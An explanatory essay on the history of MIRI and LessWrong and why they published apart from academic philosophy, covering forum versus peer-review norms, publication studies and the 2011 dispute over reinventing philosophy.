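# Why MIRI and the rationalist community worked apart from academic philosophy and cognitive science

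## MIRI, LessWrong and what it means to work outside the university

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a donor-funded nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It was among the first organisations to treat the dangers of smarter-than-human AI as a technical problem, and for about a decade its researchers worked on the theory of reasoning and decision. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, started the public forum LessWrong in 2009, and the rationalist community, a social and intellectual network, grew around it. According to the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, the community's interests include cognitive bias, existential risk and Bayesian epistemology, the theory of how evidence should change degrees of belief.

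For decades, academic philosophers had written extensively about rational choice and belief, and cognitive scientists had studied how people and animals reason and act. Yet MIRI and the writers on LessWrong published most of their work on blogs, forums and MIRI's own website, often with few references to this research. Critics charge them with reinventing existing philosophy. Defenders answer that people sometimes solve a hard problem by tackling it directly and looking for earlier work afterwards, if at all, an approach called working from first principles.

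### A short history

- 2000: Yudkowsky, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, on 27 July according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. On MIRI's own account the first goal was to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. By about 2003 Yudkowsky had realised that such a machine would not share human values automatically, and most of the institute's research effort turned to making it do so, the task that researchers now call alignment.
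- 2006: Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson became the main authors of a new group blog, Overcoming Bias. The institute also began to run the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on AI and other emerging technologies.
- 2009: In March Yudkowsky founded LessWrong and, according to the EA Forum, used his Overcoming Bias posts as its first content. He arranged them in "sequences", to be read in order, and later published them as a book.
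- 2013: The institute had just sold the Summit and handed its rationality training to a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality. In January it took its present name, and MIRI (2013) told its supporters to expect "a singular focus on research".
- 2014: Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, two of its researchers, wrote up a technical research agenda, which MIRI later named agent foundations.
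- 2017: A full-time team relaunched LessWrong after several years of decline. MIRI opened a second, more engineering-heavy line of research beside the first.
- 2018: MIRI made its research nondisclosed-by-default, meaning that results stay internal unless there is an explicit decision to release them.
- 2020: MIRI's leaders grew pessimistic that their own research directions, or the field's, would bear fruit in time.
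- 2024: MIRI made public communication and policy change its top priority. In MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) the staff explained that they had lost hope of solving alignment in time and gained a little in agreements between governments. That June, as MIRI (2024) reported, the Agent Foundations team left to work independently.

MIRI's later summaries simplify this history somewhat. MIRI (2025) gave technical research as its main focus from 2000 to about 2022. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, commissioned an outside review of MIRI's papers in 2016. The grant-maker's understanding was that MIRI mostly explained and publicised the problem for several years, and began full-time technical research only in 2013. The dated events fit Open Philanthropy's account better. So there are two different kinds of writing to compare with the academic literature.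 The essays of roughly 2006 to 2012 were for a general audience and covered reasoning, morality and much else. The mathematical papers came mostly after 2013, from a small staff whose budget was still only about $2 million a year in 2016.

By late 2026 MIRI is mainly an advocacy organisation. MIRI's *Research* page describes alignment work as "a fairly small part" of what the organisation does, and gives the current focus as an attempt to halt the development of increasingly general AI. One team addresses the public and another works on governance. Since the spring MIRI has also run a daily news service, AI StopWatch, which *Announcing* (2026) introduced. In October Soares, now MIRI's president, called for governments to stop the training of general-purpose AI systems, as IBTimes UK reported in *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* (2026).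 MIRI's separation from academic philosophy is therefore largely in the past, though LessWrong is still running and some former staff still work on the old questions.

### Agent foundations and decision theory

Agent foundations is MIRI's mathematical and conceptual research on what it is to reason, decide and act well. One topic is logical uncertainty. The trillionth digit of pi is already fixed, for example, but someone who has not computed it still needs a sensible estimate of the probability that it is a 7. Ordinary probability theory does not allow for such an estimate because it assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Another topic is how a system can reason reliably about computations like its own, including those of a successor it might build.

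Decision theory is much older, and philosophers, economists and statisticians have all contributed to it. It studies which option a person or machine should choose, given what it believes and wants. Causal decision theory, the leading view among philosophers, evaluates an act by what it would cause. Its opponents point to cases in which someone has already predicted the choice and arranged the rewards accordingly. These cases interested MIRI a good deal because others can predict what a computer program will do by reading or copying it.

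### How academic fields certify work

Few philosophical disputes can be settled by experiment, so philosophers rely heavily on each other's judgement. A philosopher with a new argument sends an anonymized manuscript to a journal. The editor may reject it at once or send it to referees, often two, who work in the area, don't know whose paper it is, and stay anonymous themselves. They recommend rejection, acceptance or, very often, another round of revision. This commonly takes many months, and the selective journals reject the great majority of submissions. Cognitive science works in much the same way, except that referees more often know who the authors are, conference papers matter more, and referees usually have data and methods to check as well as arguments.

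Referees also expect an author to show who has held the view before, what objections others have raised and what the new paper adds. A referee who has published on the subject will notice a missing predecessor. This requirement makes it harder to present an old idea as a new one, and it forces newcomers to answer objections that are already on record. But the work is slow, and it suits problems that already have a literature. An author whose question nobody has asked in quite that form must first persuade the referees that it belongs in their journal.

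Grants, posts and students all depend on these publications. Funding agencies ask panels of researchers to rank proposals, and the panels look at what each applicant has published. Hiring committees do the same, and universities usually ask outside scholars for letters about a candidate's work before making a post permanent. People who get such posts train doctoral students, who spend years reading the literature under supervision before adding to it and who later referee other people's papers.

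Someone outside this loop may still do excellent work, but they lack a mark of quality that a stranger can rely on without redoing the work. Open Philanthropy faced this problem when it considered funding MIRI. It described the institute as "not a part of mainstream academia" and found few people who clearly had the right background to evaluate the research.

### Four ways of being apart

"Outside academia" can mean several things, and arguments about MIRI often slide from one to another.

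Venue concerns where the work appears, whether in a refereed journal or conference, or in a forum post or a report on the institute's own site. Literature concerns whether the work engages with what others have already written. A citation gap, which is the absence of references to earlier work on the same question, is easily confused with rediscovery, which is arriving independently at an idea already in print. A citation gap does not prove that the ideas are old, because an author can leave out relevant references and still have something new.

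Money concerns who funds the work and what they want to see first. A university or public agency usually wants evidence of academic standing, while a private donor can ask for anything or nothing in particular. Disclosure concerns whether outsiders can see the results.

A group can be apart in one of these respects and ordinary in another. A chemist at a drug company draws a corporate salary and may keep results secret for years, but knows the literature thoroughly and publishes in journals when the company allows it. A philosophy professor who blogs is publishing outside the usual venues but is otherwise an ordinary academic. MIRI is mixed too. Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar's 2015 paper on reflective reasoning came out in the proceedings of an academic conference on theorem proving, when donors were paying for MIRI's research. MIRI's recent governance work is even closer to academic publishing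 habits. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues put forward a draft agreement through the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scholarly society, and in mid-2026 MIRI had six papers accepted at a workshop of a leading machine learning conference. MIRI's funding is still as unlike a university's as it was before. The largest single gift in its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) is $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz.

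LessWrong is more open than most journals, because anyone can read a post for free on the day its author finishes it. But after 2018, MIRI kept its research far more closed than a university department would normally allow. A single explanation of why the community worked apart from academia would have to account for both.

### Candidate reasons

Seven explanations are worth testing, and several may hold for the same decision.

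The simplest explanation is speed. A post takes days to write and draws replies within hours, while a journal article can take a year or more to appear. That was a long delay for people who believed that dangerous AI might be built within a few decades, or sooner. If speed was the main reason, we would expect them to have had no objection to journals themselves, and to have submitted finished work to them once the urgent part was over.

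Some of the problems also fit no single subfield. Logical uncertainty belongs partly to mathematical logic, partly to probability theory and partly to philosophy, so an editor in any one of these could reasonably send the author to the other two. Open Philanthropy said more generally that MIRI's work did not always fall within a specific academic subfield. If the lack of a subfield made work harder to publish, then work on decision theory, which has its own journals and referees, should have reached journals more easily than the rest.

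Distrust of academic incentives is a separate reason for working outside the university, since it would keep people away even from journals that were quick and welcoming. On this view, universities reward what is publishable, so a researcher who needs a job will drift towards small, safe additions to an existing debate. Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) is about how institutions get stuck in arrangements that serve nobody's real aims.

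Another factor was that MIRI's funding did not depend on academic standing. Its researchers could ignore the journals and still draw a salary as long as donors thought the research worthwhile, whereas a young academic philosopher who did the same would soon have to find other work. This funding made the separation possible but doesn't explain why anyone wanted it, so there was probably some other reason as well.

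One reason MIRI gave for its 2018 policy was that its results could be dangerous, since an insight into how reasoning works might help someone build the systems MIRI was worried about. This reason conflicts with the argument from speed, which favours posting everything immediately. It also doesn't explain the citation gap, because adding references to a public essay reveals nothing dangerous.

The remaining two explanations are less flattering, one to the community and one to academia. Members of the community may have lacked academic training. Yudkowsky did not attend high school or university, and Soares came to MIRI from software engineering at Google and Microsoft. People without a doctorate in a field may not know that a literature on their topic exists, what the topic is called there, or how to write a paper that referees in the field would accept.

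Or perhaps academics were not interested. For years very few of them thought the risks of advanced AI were a respectable subject, so MIRI and the rationalists had few academics to discuss them with. It is hard to say how far this was the academics' own doing. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic" way of communicating had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, and had made some of them reluctant to work on it for fear of being associated with MIRI.

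## LessWrong as a place to publish: posts, votes and comments instead of journals

A philosophy journal's referees judge a paper before most readers can see it. On LessWrong, an established member can publish a post at any time, and readers then judge it in public by voting and commenting.

### From draft to archive

A member writes a draft, shows it to a few people if they want advice, and publishes it themselves. According to the *New User's Guide to LessWrong*, written by the site's lead moderator, moderators read every newcomer's first post and first comment before it goes live. If they reject one, they give the writer feedback and display the text, without the username, on a public page so that other people can check their decisions. Hardly any journals display the papers they reject. After accepting a first post, the moderators usually monitor the writer's next few.

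Readers upvote writing they want to see more of and downvote writing they want to see less of. The total, known as karma, affects how prominently a post appears. Readers who feel strongly can cast a strong vote. Votes also carry more weight when they come from members whose own writing has been upvoted, so a popular, long-standing member can do much more for a post than a philosophy professor who has just joined. Comments have a second vote for agreement, so readers can reward a good argument even if they reject its conclusion.

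Authors often reply to comments within hours, and they can correct a post as soon as someone finds a mistake. The moderators designed the site to make commenting on old posts easy, though members say these comments often go unanswered. The moderators again review writers whose karma turns negative or who get several downvoted submissions in a row, and can warn them, limit how often they post or ban them.

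Moderators also influence how many people see a post. They decide which posts can appear on the front page, favoring subjects of lasting interest over news and community business. They also "curate" a few posts they think are especially worth reading, which stay near the top of the page for a while and are emailed to subscribers.

The last step is an annual review. Each December, members nominate posts from the previous calendar year that still seem valuable, write reviews of them and vote on a ranking. The results for 2023 came out in February 2025. Journal editors seldom reassess a paper a year after accepting it. However, the members who vote in the review are the same ones who voted on the posts originally, so it corrects hasty judgments better than mistakes they share.

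Technical work on AI alignment has a more selective site, the Alignment Forum. It opened in October 2018 and replaced an earlier Agent Foundations Forum, according to the EA Forum's entry *AI Alignment Forum*. Anyone can read it, and its posts also appear on LessWrong, but only members can post there directly. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (2025) reports that candidates have to win "significant trust" from existing members, for example by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong, and that a job in alignment research is not enough. (Transformer is a publication about AI whose main funder is Coefficient Giving.) The forum's gatekeepers therefore assess a person's record within the community, while a journal's referees are supposed to assess a single paper without knowing who wrote it.

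### Rules on AI-written text

The moderators have also had to set rules for text from large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. In their first guideline, they told authors to spend at least a minute on every 50 words of AI-assisted writing, to leave out anything they could not verify, and to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. The last condition amounted to a ban, which the moderators later admitted they had enforced fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on everyone else.

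*New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* replaced the guideline in March 2026. Text now counts as "LLM output" if a model wrote it, even if a person then edited it, or if a model substantially revised a person's draft. Authors must put such text in a block that names the model or in a labeled collapsible section. Light editing by a model does not count, and neither does code. Authors may also use facts and arguments they found with a model's help if they write them up in their own words.

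Detection software scores each post for signs of AI writing. Since the change, the site automatically rejects high-scoring posts by established members as well as by newcomers. The policy allows first-time users almost no AI text. People who are not fluent in English can write in their own language and ask a model for a word-for-word translation.

The moderators explained the policy in terms of testimony. Readers assume that people believe what they publish under their own name and can say why, but if a model wrote a sentence, the person may not believe it. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, objected that the rules seemed to cover several of Nanda's widely read posts, which began as dictation that a model then tidied up. The moderators answered that those posts were fine. Another member cared more about whether a model had supplied the facts in a post than about whether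 it had written the words. This complaint seems fair, because the policy makes it easier to hold an author to a claim but doesn't require anyone to check the claim before it appears.

### What members expect of each other

LessWrong authors have a literature to master, but much of it is the forum's own. Yudkowsky's original Sequences ran to about 700 posts. An edited version has about 400, and a selection for beginners has 50. In the *New User's Guide to LessWrong*, the lead moderator compares knowing their main concepts to knowing calculus at a mathematics conference. Newcomers are more likely to be accepted if their first post shows that they understand this material.

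Under the guide, writers should also address arguments already made on LessWrong about their topic. Moderators may reject a post that ignores an earlier discussion there, and will then point the writer to that discussion. The guide contains no similar request to look in philosophy or psychology journals, so someone who repeats an old argument from a philosophy journal will hear about it only if a reader happens to know the article.

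The community values reading. Yudkowsky made scholarship one of his "twelve virtues" of rationality and told his readers to study many sciences, with probability theory, social psychology and decision theory among the most important. But this advice is about what to know, and it does not require an author to find and cite earlier work on a question.

In a 2014 comment, Yudkowsky estimated that 60% of the content of the Sequences was standard positions, 25% was ideas that someone could find elsewhere by looking hard, and 15% was original. He thought the lively tone might have led people to believe that more of it was new, though he also saw some originality in how he had chosen and combined the ideas. When Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger in the community, reread the Sequences, they seemed to him like a "cleverly presented version of Philosophy 101". But he remembered being shocked and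 excited by them the first time, although he already had a philosophy degree.

These percentages are only Yudkowsky's guess about his own work. If they are roughly right, most of the community's founding text restated ideas already in print, and he acknowledged this when the subject came up. The lack of references hurt readers who wanted to follow an idea further, because they could not easily tell the standard 60% from the original 15%.

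Members also like writers to say how sure they are, preferably with a number. The guide's example is giving something a 1% chance or lower instead of calling it "extremely unlikely". Members applaud people who admit a mistake, and try to work out what evidence would change their own minds. Academic credentials count for little in principle, since anyone can post and arguments are supposed to be judged on their merits. This suits a community with many self-taught members, but it is less helpful to readers who cannot follow an argument and want to know whether specialists accept it. The author's stated confidence is a poor substitute for specialists' judgment, because an author who doesn't know the standard objection may still be very confident.

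### The forum and the journal compared

| | LessWrong | A typical philosophy journal |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | None for established members; newcomers wait for a moderator | Many months, often including a round of revision |
| Who filters | Moderators for newcomers, then any member who votes | An editor, then often two specialists |
| What they look for | Clear reasoning, interest to members, knowledge of earlier LessWrong discussions | A sound argument that adds something to the literature |
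| Anonymity | Secret votes; comments under a name or lasting pseudonym | Anonymous referees, who often don't know the author's name either |
| Earlier academic work | Welcome but optional | Necessary, and referees can insist on it |
| After publication | Comments, corrections, annual review | Replies in later articles |

LessWrong and journals both allow anonymous criticism. A LessWrong member can downvote a famous author's post in secret, but has to comment under a name or pseudonym to give reasons. A journal referee can give reasons anonymously, though usually only the editor and the author see the report. Fame can also affect the verdict more on LessWrong than at a journal, because voters know who wrote the post.

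Publishing through conferences and journals takes much longer than posting on LessWrong. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months. Philosophy can take far longer. Ben Levinstein and Soares presented a decision theory paper, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, at a workshop in March 2017. The version they edited for *The Journal of Philosophy* is dated November 2019, 32 months later, according to MIRI's *Revisions*, a list of papers that changed substantially after MIRI first put them online. Levinstein and Soares must have been responsible for some of that delay themselves.

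MIRI often published work in a form between a forum post and a journal article. *The Value Learning Problem*, a paper by Soares about how a machine could learn what people value, is one example.

1. On 29 January 2015 MIRI put the paper on its website as a technical report. From that day anyone could read it, criticise it or build on it.
2. On 5 March 2016, just over 13 months later, a revised version followed.
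3. Soares presented the revised version at a workshop on the ethics of AI, part of that year's International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence.
4. In 2018 the paper appeared again in a book, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security*.

The people the paper was mainly for could read it more than a year before it reached an academic audience. This fits the explanation that MIRI wanted speed, and so would publish immediately and submit to academic venues later. Another 2015 report, on estimating the probability of logical statements, appeared on MIRI's website eight months before the version for a conference on artificial general intelligence.

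However, the same list gives no academic venue for some of the work. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* appeared as a working paper in 2010, followed in 2018 by an edited version. Eight years was enough time to approach a journal, so haste cannot be the whole explanation. Among the academic venues, workshops generally review papers more lightly than journals do, and a workshop on the ethics of AI might not have a referee who knew the philosophical literature on value. The list gives dates and venues but not the reasons for each change, so it cannot show how much the reviewers improved the papers.

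### Studies of how the field publishes

The largest survey of alignment writing, *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022), supports the idea that theory in particular ended up on forums. It collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 alignment papers from arXiv, where researchers post papers without waiting for referees. It used a language model to represent each title and abstract as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar subjects, and then an algorithm to sort the texts into five groups.

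The largest group, called alignment foundations, had 988 texts and overlaps heavily with MIRI's agent foundations. Most of this work appeared on the Alignment Forum, as did most work on human values and AI governance. More applied research, such as work on language models and on systems that learn by trial and error, appeared mostly on arXiv. Forum posts usually had one author or a small team, and a few people wrote a disproportionate share of the foundations group. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, both MIRI researchers, had 95 and 94 texts in it.

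This pattern could arise because theoretical work had no natural academic subfield, while applied work could go to machine learning conferences. It could also arise because the theorists lacked academic training or already had all their readers on the forum. The study compares two places that publish without referees, so it does not really measure who avoids peer review. Kirchner and colleagues also chose the number of groups and named them, so another team might have drawn the boundaries elsewhere.

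About half the respondents to a 2022 survey called the Alignment Forum their main platform for sharing research, according to a LessWrong post, *Unintentional AI safety research*. Academic reviewers can miss all of the work shared there. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed research on AI safety, leaves out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, though it acknowledges that they are central platforms for some communities. A student who learns the subject from a review like this one will not come across what LessWrong authors wrote, and those authors need not look in journals, so each group can neglect the other's work.

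In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (*First Monday*, 2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examine four activities in the AI safety community: building a community through forums and career advice, forecasting AI progress, writing research papers and running prize competitions. They argue that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. A student may find the ideas on a forum, take career advice from its members, and later publish there for the same people to judge. This is a good reason to want some outside judges, although it doesn't show that the insiders judge badly.

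Research published at conferences can be insular too. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. AI ethics is a neighbouring field more concerned with present harms such as discrimination. Among authors with at least two of the selected papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within a single field. About 5% of papers accounted for over 85% of the links between the two fields. These researchers submit their work to referees, so peer review alone evidently does not bring researchers into contact with neighbouring fields.

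By the 2020s, academic conferences were publishing a good deal of safety research, but mainly in computer science. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 safety papers, of which 97.1% came from conferences on machine learning and language processing and only 63 from three ethics conferences. About 1% of the safety papers studied people. The sample did not include philosophy journals, so it doesn't show how much work reached them. It suggests that when alignment research moved closer to universities, it moved towards engineering, which did little to increase contact with philosophy or cognitive science.

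In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) read ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations seriously. With only ten papers and one reader, the study can't establish much.

The charge of reinvention depends mostly on citations, and there is little evidence about them. Roytburg and Miller measured co-authorship because they considered citation data too noisy, and Kirchner and colleagues followed references only to gather papers for comparison. Comparing how often LessWrong posts and journal articles on the same questions cite philosophy would test the citation gap more directly.

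### Thorstad's case for peer review

The philosopher David Thorstad argued against bypassing peer review in June 2023. He was writing about effective altruism, whose members publish on similar forums and overlap with the rationalist community. He said that most readers cannot judge an article for themselves, and that journals provide specialist reviewers who can be frank because they are anonymous, and editors who can make an author respond to the reviewers' criticisms.

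In Thorstad's view, forum comments do none of this reliably. They arrive after publication, often from people with no training in the subject. Critics may soften their criticism to stay on good terms with the author or with a funder who will read it. A commenter also cannot make an author revise anything, however good the objection. Thorstad also thinks that academics expect unrefereed writing to be poor and so ignore it, including the parts that deserve attention.

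He accepts that peer review is slow and sometimes arbitrary, but he points to evidence from leading economics journals that the papers referees liked best were later cited the most. This gives referees' judgement some limited support, since the academics who cite papers tend to share the referees' tastes.

The usual reply is that public comment catches errors faster. Peer review may take months and involve only two or three close readers, while a popular post can draw dozens of critics the same day. A mostly critical article in Transformer credits LessWrong and the Alignment Forum with detailed, quick and good-faith discussion that is rare in traditional venues.

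The reply is convincing for some errors. Many LessWrong readers are programmers or mathematicians, and they can spot a gap in a proof or a bad statistical inference without special knowledge of the literature. But errors can still go uncorrected for years. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's paper on predictions of AI appeared in an edited volume in November 2012 and was publicly available, yet MIRI did not add a warning that a dataset error lay behind the original findings until October 2017. Comments also depend on what readers feel like discussing. When a member posted the abstract and introduction of Ahmed and colleagues' study on LessWrong, the few replies were about how hard the text was to read.

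Readers can notice that a post has overlooked earlier work only if they know that work, and the people most likely to know it are academics in the field. If Thorstad is right that these academics have mostly stopped reading, more comments or faster ones will not help much. Philosophers do sometimes take part, as when William MacAskill criticised MIRI's functional decision theory on LessWrong in 2019. But a journal editor can invite a philosopher to review a paper, and the forum has no way to do the same when a post needs it. Something similar has happened in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. According to Transformer, researchers in language processing have complained that newcomers from the safety community avoid mainstream academic venues and tend to "rediscover" existing methods.

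People in the field also mainly give reasons other than speed for staying away. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote on LessWrong in 2023 that he had asked safety researchers outside academia why they did not publish in machine learning venues. Some said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Others did not know how to write such papers, or were busy with other things and did not want to. This is one professor's informal summary, and it concerns machine learning more than philosophy. But the first two answers suggest a community that already had its audience and lacked academic training, which faster journals would not change.

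## The 2011 dispute over reinventing philosophy

On 20 March 2011 Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote a philosophy blog and later ran MIRI, told LessWrong's readers that their usual philosophical views had been standard in one branch of academic philosophy for half a century. He thought those views were mostly right but complained that members ignored the professionals who shared them. Yudkowsky disagreed in the comments, and the two argued at great length. Both belonged to the community and gave examples, so their exchange helps show what people mean when they accuse LessWrong of reinventing philosophy.

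### Quine and LessWrong

Muehlhauser was referring to Quinean naturalism, the branch of philosophy named after the Harvard philosopher W.V. Quine. Quine thought science could not be justified from outside, by first establishing truths through reflection alone, as earlier philosophers had often hoped. He thought we have to study the world, including our own minds, with the science we already have, using parts of it to correct other parts. A naturalist therefore investigates knowledge by studying how people get from sensory signals to a theory of the world, which is largely a question for psychology. On this view, philosophy is continuous with science, and philosophers' intuitions have no special authority.

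Muehlhauser found the same outlook all over LessWrong. Its members saw human beings as wholly part of nature and rejected libertarian free will, the idea that people make choices not determined by prior causes. They often preferred to show that an old question was confused rather than answer it as posed. They also accepted that a brain can check its own reliability only by using itself. Yudkowsky had written that he had never heard of a central collection of this kind of philosophy. Muehlhauser replied that hundreds of philosophers were doing it, including Hilary Kornblith, Stephen Stich, and Paul and Patricia Churchland. He conceded that they were a minority and that most philosophers still paid little attention to cognitive science.

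Not everyone accepted the label. A professional philosopher with the username "djc", whom another member later identified as David Chalmers, thought LessWrong was closer to logical empiricism with a computational twist. Logical empiricists such as Rudolf Carnap wanted to reconstruct knowledge from observation and formal logic, and Quine was one of their best-known critics. Other members noticed echoes of the pragmatists William James and Charles Peirce. So Muehlhauser's account of LessWrong's intellectual ancestry was probably too simple. But these alternatives are even older than Quine's naturalism, so they don't make LessWrong's outlook any newer.

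### The "nearest neighbor" reply

Yudkowsky was not much interested in the parallels. He said he had rejected libertarian free will at about fourteen and thought this step too obvious to count as an achievement. He cared more about explaining why people find free will puzzling. If a brain has to mark several actions as reachable before it can choose one, its owner will feel that several futures are open, even if earlier causes fully determine the choice. Yudkowsky said he had seen this kind of explanation only in the work of the AI researcher Gary Drescher, and had heard that it might be in some books by Daniel Dennett that he hadn't read. Another member pointed out that Dennett was a leading mainstream philosopher, so finding it there would prove Muehlhauser's point.

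Muehlhauser then listed more than 20 useful contributions from philosophy. They included Alfred Tarski's theory of truth, Michael Bratman's account of intention, and a 2004 book by Michael Bishop and J.D. Trout on improving human judgment, published two years before Yudkowsky's first post on Overcoming Bias. Another was reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting general principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit together. Nelson Goodman described it, John Rawls made it famous in ethics, and Yudkowsky's plan for a safe AI relied on it.

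Yudkowsky rejected most of the examples of useful philosophy he discussed. He counted Tarski as a mathematician and Judea Pearl, who had worked out a mathematical theory of causation, as an AI researcher. He called Dennett a known exception, and said many programmers could see functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a mind, for themselves. One member complained that he was defining philosophy as whatever he disliked. The complaint seems right. If a good idea stops being philosophy as soon as a mathematician or programmer can claim it, no list of examples could have persuaded him. A commenter who taught philosophy suggested that he say in advance what a worthwhile contribution would look like.

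He also wrongly recalled that, when Pearl was working, most philosophers thought causation was an illusion produced by correlation. A member replied that David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker and Wesley Salmon had all worked on causation or the logic behind it without holding that view, and that, as far as the member could remember, Pearl cited them. Muehlhauser, for his part, took predicate logic off his list after Yudkowsky objected to it.

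Yudkowsky's main defence was that he had invented his positions "on the fly" when he needed them for his work on AI, and had then searched online for the "philosophical nearest neighbor". He wrote that some wheels are "cheaper to reinvent than to look up and then modify." Muehlhauser agreed that this was sometimes true, took Yudkowsky's word that he had come up with most of the ideas himself, and considered the matter settled.

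This dispute shows two of the possible reasons for working apart. Yudkowsky was in a hurry, and he distrusted philosophy because he thought philosophers preferred admiring their problems to solving them. But his mistake about causation, and his surprise that there were more than a few naturalistic philosophers, suggest that lack of training also played a part. It is hard to give his distrust full weight because he had read so little philosophy.

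### Muehlhauser's attack on philosophy

Muehlhauser criticized philosophy too, in a follow-up titled *Philosophy: A Diseased Discipline* (2011). He wrote that philosophers rely on intuition without understanding how brains produce it. He thought naturalists were better, but he still found far more useful work in cognitive neuroscience, behavioral economics, statistics and AI. In his view, naturalists spent their time defending basic points against colleagues, reinterpreting David Hume yet again, and patching old theories that they should have thrown away. He thought journals made things worse by favoring established debates, so that it was easier to publish on familiar puzzles about the definition of knowledge than on how a superintelligent machine might keep its goals through millions of changes to itself.

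According to a paper on the website The Inexact Sciences, rationalists also complain that promising undergraduates who notice the field's confusions don't go on to graduate school, and that professors prefer students who will agree with them. If so, the field would have trouble correcting itself. But the same worry applies to a forum whose moderators look for newcomers familiar with its founder's essays.

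Muehlhauser advised people with a hard problem to look first in the cognitive science and AI literature, or to try thinking like an AI programmer. If they needed philosophy, they could ask a fellow rationalist who knew the field what the standard positions were, and read only what looked useful.

But he wanted to keep academic habits of writing. He wished Yudkowsky's best ideas were not scattered over hundreds of posts in a private vocabulary. He thought authors should use standard terms, keep articles short and always cite the relevant work, and that an author who couldn't find any had almost certainly not looked hard enough. On this point he differed from Yudkowsky much more than the title of his post suggests.

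The philosophers who replied also disagreed with each other. "djc" thought it "perfectly healthy" for LessWrong to mostly ignore the profession. He wrote that groups working in relative isolation make mistakes and reinvent things but also come up with new ideas. He was more worried that LessWrong's ideas weren't reaching academic philosophers. He had sent Yudkowsky's paper on timeless decision theory to five leading decision theorists, and those who answered had not grasped its main idea, which he blamed on unclear writing. The commenter who taught philosophy found some of LessWrong valuable but said that most of it was neither new nor surprising.

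Another commenter, who had studied philosophy for about twelve years before moving into programming, often read debates among scientists and engineers and wished the participants had first read a particular philosopher. The commenter argued that nobody would tell people to invent their own mathematics and look up the closest existing work later, and asked why philosophy should be different. The comparison is not exact, because mathematicians agree on far more than philosophers do, and a newcomer can adopt their results. But philosophers have a stock of known objections, which is useful even to someone who accepts none of their theories.

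### The metaethics example

Metaethics is the study of what moral claims are about and what could make them true. Yudkowsky wanted answers to these questions because he hoped to give a machine human values. Metaethics is also the only subject on which both men named an academic position to compare with Yudkowsky's.

On Yudkowsky's account, when people call something right, they are referring to the answer to an enormous question, which covers everything they care about, the arguments that would move them, and the changes they would want to make to themselves if they fully understood their own minds. Nobody has worked out the answer, so people can be mistaken about what is right. He restated the view in *By Which It May Be Judged* (2012), where he compared morality to arithmetic. If a heap of two apples is next to a heap of three, their product is six, although there is no six anywhere on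 the table. Similarly, some acts are wrong even though no "Stone Tablet" in the universe lists right and wrong.

He also imagined a species that cares only about sorting pebbles into prime-sized heaps. He argued that murder is wrong whether or not the pebble-sorters care about it, just as five is prime whether or not humans care about primes.

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit had developed moral functionalism in the 1990s. As they explain in *Moral Functionalism* (2023), the theory starts from folk morality, the moral beliefs that ordinary people more or less share. Some of these beliefs connect plain facts with moral verdicts (killing is usually wrong), some connect moral ideas with each other (whatever is best is permissible), and others connect moral beliefs with behavior (people who think they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians).

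Now write all of folk morality as one long sentence, T, and replace every moral word with a variable. "Killing is usually wrong, and people tend to avoid what they believe is wrong" becomes "Killing usually has x, and people tend to avoid what they believe has x." This makes it possible to define "right" without using any moral words:

y is right if and only if there are properties x₁, …, xₙ such that T(x₁, …, xₙ) is true and y has xᵢ.

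Here xᵢ is the variable that replaced "right". To be right is to have whatever property plays the role that folk morality gives to rightness. Current folk morality contains contradictions and bad attitudes, so Jackson and Pettit would base the definition on "mature folk morality", what people would arrive at after enough reflection. Analytic descriptivism is the more general view that moral sentences describe how things are, and that analyzing their meaning would show how to describe the same things in nonmoral words.

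| | Yudkowsky | Jackson and Pettit |
|---|---|---|
| What makes moral claims true | Ordinary facts and a logical standard | Properties that nonmoral words could describe |
| Why people can be wrong today | Nobody has worked out the full answer | Folk morality is not yet mature |
| Where the standard comes from | What human minds value and would accept on reflection | A theory that speakers learn along with moral language |
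| Purpose | Saying what an AI should aim at | Explaining what moral words mean and why they are useful |

The first two rows match closely, as Yudkowsky himself noted. In an interview published the same month as Muehlhauser's first post, he suggested "moral functionalism" and "analytic descriptivism" as search terms for his view, and "mature folk morality" as a search term for what a powerful AI should follow. But he told Muehlhauser that the academic versions were "never quite exactly right". Philosophers had reached them from different premises and had not designed them with AI in mind.

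The last two rows give him some support. A theory of what moral words mean can leave their exact content open, but an engineer eventually has to specify it. In 2011 Yudkowsky had not specified it either. He had only an outline of what a machine should work out, and most of that outline could have come from Jackson and Pettit.

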